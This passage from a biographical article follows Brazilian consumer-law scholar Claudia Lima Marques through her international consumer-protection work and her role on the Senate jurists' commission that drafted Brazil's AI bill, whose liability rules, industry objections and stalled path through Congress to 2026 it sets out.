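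From 2006 she was Brazil's delegate to the preparatory work for an Organization of American States conference on private international law, and she drafted Brazil's proposal for a convention on the law applicable to consumer contracts. Under the proposal, the law of the consumer's own country would have protected people who bought from home, unless the parties had chosen a law more favourable to the consumer. Canada and the United States submitted competing proposals. The American one concentrated on cheap ways for consumers to get their money back, which matters greatly when a claim is worth less than a lawyer's fee. But a small-claims judge still has to know which country's law determines whether the buyer is owed anything. The states did not adopt a consumer convention.

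Marques has had more success at the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers based in London, where she has chaired the committee on the international protection of consumers since 2008. In 2012 the association adopted the committee's Sofia Statement, whose principles include the vulnerability of consumers, the application of the law most favourable to them, and responsible lending. The principles do not bind any state or court, but they contain the idea behind Brazil's stalled convention.

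Brazil also proposed a treaty at the Hague Conference on Private International Law to help tourists who have a dispute with a business abroad. A tourist overcharged by a hotel may have to fly home before a local court can hear the case. Marques joined the Justice Ministry's working group on the project in 2013 and was one of Brazil's experts at a meeting in The Hague in September 2019. The project did not lead to a treaty, and the Conference turned to a practical guide instead.

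The World Tourism Organization adopted an International Code for the Protection of Tourists, for which Marques served as an independent expert. Brazil joined the code in October 2023. Because the code is voluntary, it doesn't give overcharged tourists a new court in which to sue.

Since 1992, Marques has advised the Brazilian officials who prepare meetings of Mercosur's justice ministers. The bloc's Santa Maria Protocol of 1996 was meant to determine which courts should hear consumer disputes. It never came into force, but according to Klausner, Brazilian courts sometimes take its provisions into account.

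Resolution 11/2021, by contrast, is an adopted text. It defines hypervulnerable consumers as people whose age, gender, health or social circumstances make it especially hard for them to exercise their rights. Children, older people, migrants and tourists can qualify. Under the resolution, member states should remove obstacles to these consumers' access to justice and encourage suppliers to treat them appropriately, but each country largely decides how. The resolution's vocabulary matches the Brazilian scholarship to which Marques contributed. But Argentina had introduced a similar definition in 2020, so the wording alone does not show that she directly influenced the resolution.

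Her work in Argentina involved binding legislation. In 2011 and 2012 she and Benjamin were members of a group that advised the commission drafting the country's new Civil and Commercial Code on how the code should relate to consumer law. The finished code bars clauses in cross-border consumer contracts that choose the court in advance, as the digital consumer bill would do in Brazil. The group worked on a closely related subject, but her membership does not establish that she wrote or proposed this rule.

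Marques has been president of the International Association of Consumer Law, an academic association, since 2023, and was a vice-director from 2006 to 2012. She also joined the Senate's commission of jurists to update the Civil Code in 2023.

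## Her seat on the Senate's artificial intelligence commission

Marques drafted legislation for the Senate again in 2022, ten years after her general report on updating the CDC, this time as an ordinary member of a jurists' commission. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February. Its 18 members had 120 days to finish their work, a period the Senate later doubled. Their task was to draft a substitute, a single text that senators could consider in place of three pending bills on AI.

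The pending bills were short. Bill 5.051 of 2019 required AI systems to remain auxiliary to human decisions and made the supervisor of a system liable for the harm it caused. Bill 872 of 2021 listed ethical foundations and guidelines. Bill 21 of 2020, which the Chamber of Deputies had already passed, had ten articles, mostly principles and guidelines, as Gomes (2024) sets out in *Parecer*, his report as the senator in charge of the AI bills.

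Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, presided over the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who specialises in data protection, was its rapporteur, the role Marques had held on the earlier commission.

When Gomes opened the first meeting on 30 March 2022, he described the members as qualified figures from universities, legal practice and public service, but he did not explain why each was chosen. Several members were known for their work on data protection, and one, Miriam Wimmer, worked at the national data protection authority. Marques's record in consumer law probably explains her invitation, and her experience as a rapporteur may have helped, but this is an inference.

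### What she said at the public meetings

Cueva asked each member to speak for about three minutes at the first meeting. Marques joined by video and made two points, recorded in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The first was constitutional. Article 219 of the Constitution treats the domestic market as part of the national heritage, and she said that AI could attack or obscure people's equality and freedom, and could harm the market and consumer protection. She gave no example, but one would be a loan applicant rejected by a program, who cannot see how it treated other applicants and so cannot tell whether the bank treated her equally.

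Her second point was that the new law should connect, or have "dialogues," with existing law. The audio failed just before she named the digital consumer bill, which she described as an update for the digital world that the Senate had approved unanimously. She suggested that the AI law refer to existing statutes, and mentioned the 2014 internet law (the Marco Civil da Internet) and the general data protection law. She also noted that Article 219 is in the Constitution's chapter on science, technology and innovation, and said the commission should leave room for all three.

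Like Marques, other members wanted the new law to fit existing ones. Mendes had already listed consistency with current law among her premises, and Wimmer had asked the commission to preserve the concepts and principles of the data protection law. Marques was the first member to mention consumers.

On 12 May, Marques and Clara Iglesias Keller moderated a hearing on transparency, explanation, human review and the correction of bias. Marques opened and closed the panel, and Keller introduced the speakers and put the moderators' questions to them. In her opening remarks, printed in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for that day, Marques asked whether principles alone would be enough. She thought the law needed to secure individual and collective rights and to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. She also thought it needed general and concrete rules on sensitive subjects,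 vulnerable groups and accidents.

Most of the details Marques gave concerned the supply chain. An AI system can pass through a creator, an importer, a distributor, a data supplier, a certifier and a professional user, and a victim needs to know which of them to sue. Marques asked who counts as the supplier, and pointed to the company that puts its brand on a system or substantially modifies it. She also asked how the law should distinguish large companies from small ones. She said Brazil should learn from the European Union's proposed regulation, which she praised for its coherence and its dialogue between sources.

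In her view, there was already a consensus against selling AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort decisions or exploits the vulnerabilities of older people, children and people with disabilities. Closing the panel, she said its members also agreed that rights must not be rolled back. She did not specify in either set of remarks when a person should have to review a machine's decision, although that was one of the panel's subjects.

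Bruno Miragem, her UFRGS colleague and co-author, argued on behalf of Brasilcon that a right to human review of every automated decision would be impracticable. He said review should depend on how likely and how serious the harm is, or people should be able to request an audit of the whole system instead of a single decision. Diego Machado, of the Federal University of Viçosa, also doubted that the law needed to restore a general right to human review. He wanted people to be able to contest the system itself, which would require records of how its developers had built and tested it.

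Marques did not speak on 18 May, when Mendes reviewed the hearings. About 60 guests had appeared on 12 panels over four days. According to the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) of that meeting, Mendes based her review on the recordings and on notes that members sent her. Marques may have sent some, but Mendes did not attribute any particular observation to her.

### Her part in the draft

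After the hearings, the commission divided into five groups covering concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk, innovation, and supervision. Each group proposed chapters of the draft. Danilo Doneda, Miriam Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Bruno Bioni and Mariana Valente coordinated the groups, and Marques did not coordinate any of them.

Marques took part in the commission's work. Presenting the final report on 1 December 2022, Mendes thanked seven other members who had been very active in discussing, drafting and commenting on the texts, and named Marques first (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). This is the best evidence of Marques's contribution, but it is not strong. Mendes did not say which passages any of the seven had written, and over the whole speech she thanked all but three of her colleagues by name. She may have named Marques first because Marques did the most,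 or simply as a courtesy to a senior professor.

The commission approved the report at the same meeting. Mendes said that no one had dissented and that the members had not expected unanimity, and she called the report collective. Marques was therefore one of 18 people who endorsed the whole text, but the vote does not show which parts she had argued for.

The draft gives anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk, the right to know that they are dealing with AI, to receive an explanation of its decisions, to contest decisions that significantly affect them and to ask for human participation. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems, which include those used in credit assessment, recruitment, medical diagnosis and the courts, have stricter duties. They must document the systems, keep automatic logs, test reliability and work to prevent discriminatory bias.

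Systems of excessive risk are banned: subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety, systems that exploit a specific group's vulnerabilities to the same effect, and universal "social scoring" of citizens by the state. Mendes said that the CDC already prohibits similar commercial practices, so that part of the list mainly makes existing law explicit.

### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

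The liability rules apply to two kinds of company, suppliers and operators. A supplier develops or commissions an AI system to sell it or use it in a service under its own name. An operator uses the system in its own name or for its own benefit. The commission avoided the word "user" because Brazilians would take it to mean the consumer. A supplier or operator that causes harm must repair it in full, however autonomous the system is.

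The victim's burden of proof depends on the system. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, the draft imposes strict liability, and each company is liable for its own share of the harm. For all other systems, it presumes that the company was at fault unless the company proves otherwise. In consumer relations, the CDC's rules remain in force instead. They make liability both strict and joint, so the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of the liable companies.

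Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring system bought from a developer. The system wrongly matches a shopper to the unpaid debts of someone with the same name, and the bank refuses her a loan to repair her house. She borrows elsewhere on worse terms and pays R$2,000 more in interest. The CDC applies because she is a consumer. She has to show only that the faulty score caused her loss, which may be difficult if the bank would have refused her anyway. If the court treats both the bank and the developer as suppliers of the service, she can collect the full R$2,000 from the bank and leave the two companies to divide the cost.

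The companies could escape liability by proving that the service had no defect, but a score based on a stranger's debts is clearly defective. A harder case is a score that uses the right person's data but penalises her for living in a poor district. The developer would say that the system worked as designed, and the court would have to decide whether the design itself was defective.

Now suppose the same confusion affects an established wholesaler who borrows in his own name to buy stock for resale. Under the finalist interpretation he is not a consumer, and he would struggle to prove he was vulnerable. He still benefits from strict liability because credit assessment is high-risk, but he can collect from each company only its share of the harm. If a judge attributes three quarters of the harm to the developer and a quarter to the bank, the developer owes him R$1,500 and the bank R$500. If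 the developer is bankrupt, he may never recover the R$1,500, which the shopper could have collected from the bank.

The consumer clause matters even more for systems outside the high-risk list. A household budgeting app that pays the same bill twice would probably not be on that list. Under the draft's general rule, the developer could avoid liability by proving that it had tested the app carefully. But because the customer is a consumer, the CDC applies, and careful testing is no defence. Without the clause, the new law would have left some consumers worse off than before.

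Courts could keep the CDC's liability rules and still use the rest of the AI law. Miragem proposed that the new law supply criteria for finding liability within each existing regime, and warned against one general rule for every situation. A court could then treat a lender's failure to carry out a required bias test as evidence that its service was defective under the CDC. The shopper's lawyer could use the logs that the draft requires to find where the two files were confused. This would be a dialogue of sources, in which the AI law defines the duties and the CDC determines who pays.

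### Which provisions match her positions

The consumer clause fits Marques's request that the new law preserve what consumers already had. But Mendes told the commission that an earlier bill, evidently Bill 21 of 2020, already protected the CDC's liability rules. Marques may have defended the clause inside the commission, but the idea predated her appointment.

The commission's draft probably took its division between strict liability and presumed fault from Europe. At the hearings, Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo, had described a European Parliament proposal that likewise applied strict liability to high-risk applications and presumed fault to the rest. Experts at the hearings had also firmly criticised Bill 21 for making fault the main basis of liability, so the commission had support for a stricter rule from well beyond consumer law.

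The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups resembles Marques's work on hypervulnerability, and she endorsed such a ban on 12 May. However, Cueva had cited the same prohibition from the European drafts at the first meeting, before she spoke. The draft's ban is also narrower than her concept, because it covers systems that lead people to harm their health or safety. It might not cover a system that pushed confused pensioners into expensive loans, though the CDC's rules on abusive practices would.

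A smaller match is the definition of a supplier, which includes companies that provide AI systems free of charge. This definition goes further than her argument about free services because it does not require the supplier to earn anything.

### Industry's objections

Banks, software companies, Google and Meta all had representatives at the hearings. Renato Leite Monteiro spoke on Marques's panel as Twitter's head of privacy and data protection. He accepted that Brazilian law already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but said this should not mean publishing source code, because companies have trade secrets to protect, most people could not use the code, and disclosing how a system works may help others manipulate it. He also warned that a new law should not create further barriers to entering the market, because that could increase the power of companies already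 there.

Miragem answered the first objection by proposing two required levels of disclosure, with a simple, accessible explanation for the public and the technical detail for auditors and public authorities. Machado likewise suggested that a trusted third party could be given restricted access to a system's records. These proposals largely meet the concern about secrecy, since a refused borrower needs to know which data lowered her score and how to correct them, not how the software calculates it. Miragem added that the Superior Court of Justice already recognises a duty of transparency about credit scores but has not settled what lenders must disclose or how. He thought Congress should settle this.

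Monteiro's own example also supports outside scrutiny. In October 2020, Twitter users complained that the company's photo-cropping software treated people unequally. Twitter tested the software, confirmed a small disparity and began to remove automatic cropping in 2021. It corrected the fault voluntarily, but only after the people affected noticed it. A person with an unfair credit score sees only her own result, so she is much less likely to notice the unfairness.

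The warning about new competitors is harder to answer, because documentation and testing cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. Marques implied this when she asked how the law should distinguish between them. The draft limits the burden by reserving most of these duties for high-risk systems and by letting the authorities approve "sandboxes", which are supervised trials of new products. But a start-up that makes credit-scoring software would still have to meet the high-risk requirements.

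Companies could also object that strict liability makes them pay even when they have taken every reasonable precaution. This would change little for lenders and shops, because they already face strict liability towards consumers. It would change more for people harmed outside consumer relations, such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty recruitment program. An employer might respond by abandoning such programs. Whether that would be good or bad depends on whether the programs were fairer than the managers they replaced.

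Members of the commission disagreed more about how to regulate AI than about whether to do so. Thiago Sombra cited an estimate by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, that AI could add up to 7% to Brazil's GDP by 2030. Estela Aranha argued that clear rules give businesses the legal certainty they need to invest.

### The AI bill in Congress

The commission delivered its report to Pacheco in December 2022. By then it had received 102 written submissions and held an international seminar as well as the hearings. In the Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Cueva described the text as an attempt to "regulate without suffocating". Pacheco introduced the AI bill in 2023. According to Gomes, it was based largely on the jurists' draft. The bill had 45 articles and included a chapter on the liability of suppliers and operators.

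In August 2023 the Senate set up a committee of senators to examine the AI bill together with other bills on the subject. One of those, Bill 145 of 2024, would have amended the Consumer Defense Code (CDC) to ban advertisements with AI-manipulated images or voices unless the person shown had consented and the advertiser told consumers about the manipulation. Senator Marcos Pontes proposed replacing the whole AI bill with a 22-article text with its own liability rules.

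The Senate passed a revised AI bill in December 2024. It kept the consumer clause, so the CDC would continue to govern harm in consumer relations, but dropped the commission's two-part rule. In other cases, judges would apply the Civil Code and existing special laws, taking account of a system's autonomy and risk. The wholesaler would therefore lose the certainty of strict liability he would have had under the 2022 draft, while the shopper's position would stay the same.

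The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro had not finished his report and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). Two weeks later the science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who use AI. It provides for transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and anti-discrimination audits, TeleSíntese reports in *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Several of these rights overlap with those in the jurists' draft, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills if both advanced.

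In July the Chamber postponed the vote on the AI bill until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes the result as a regulatory vacuum for companies, which also had to adapt to the electoral court's rules on AI. Consumers still have some protection, because the CDC already covers faulty credit scores. The delay matters more to people outside consumer relations and to anyone who needs the bill's new rights to explanation and human participation.

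The debate had meanwhile widened beyond consumer protection. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that specialists and government representatives at a Senate hearing on 3 August argued that the law should protect journalism and copyright without preventing innovation. Ribeiro was still the bill's rapporteur on 25 August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), and the Chamber had not yet voted.
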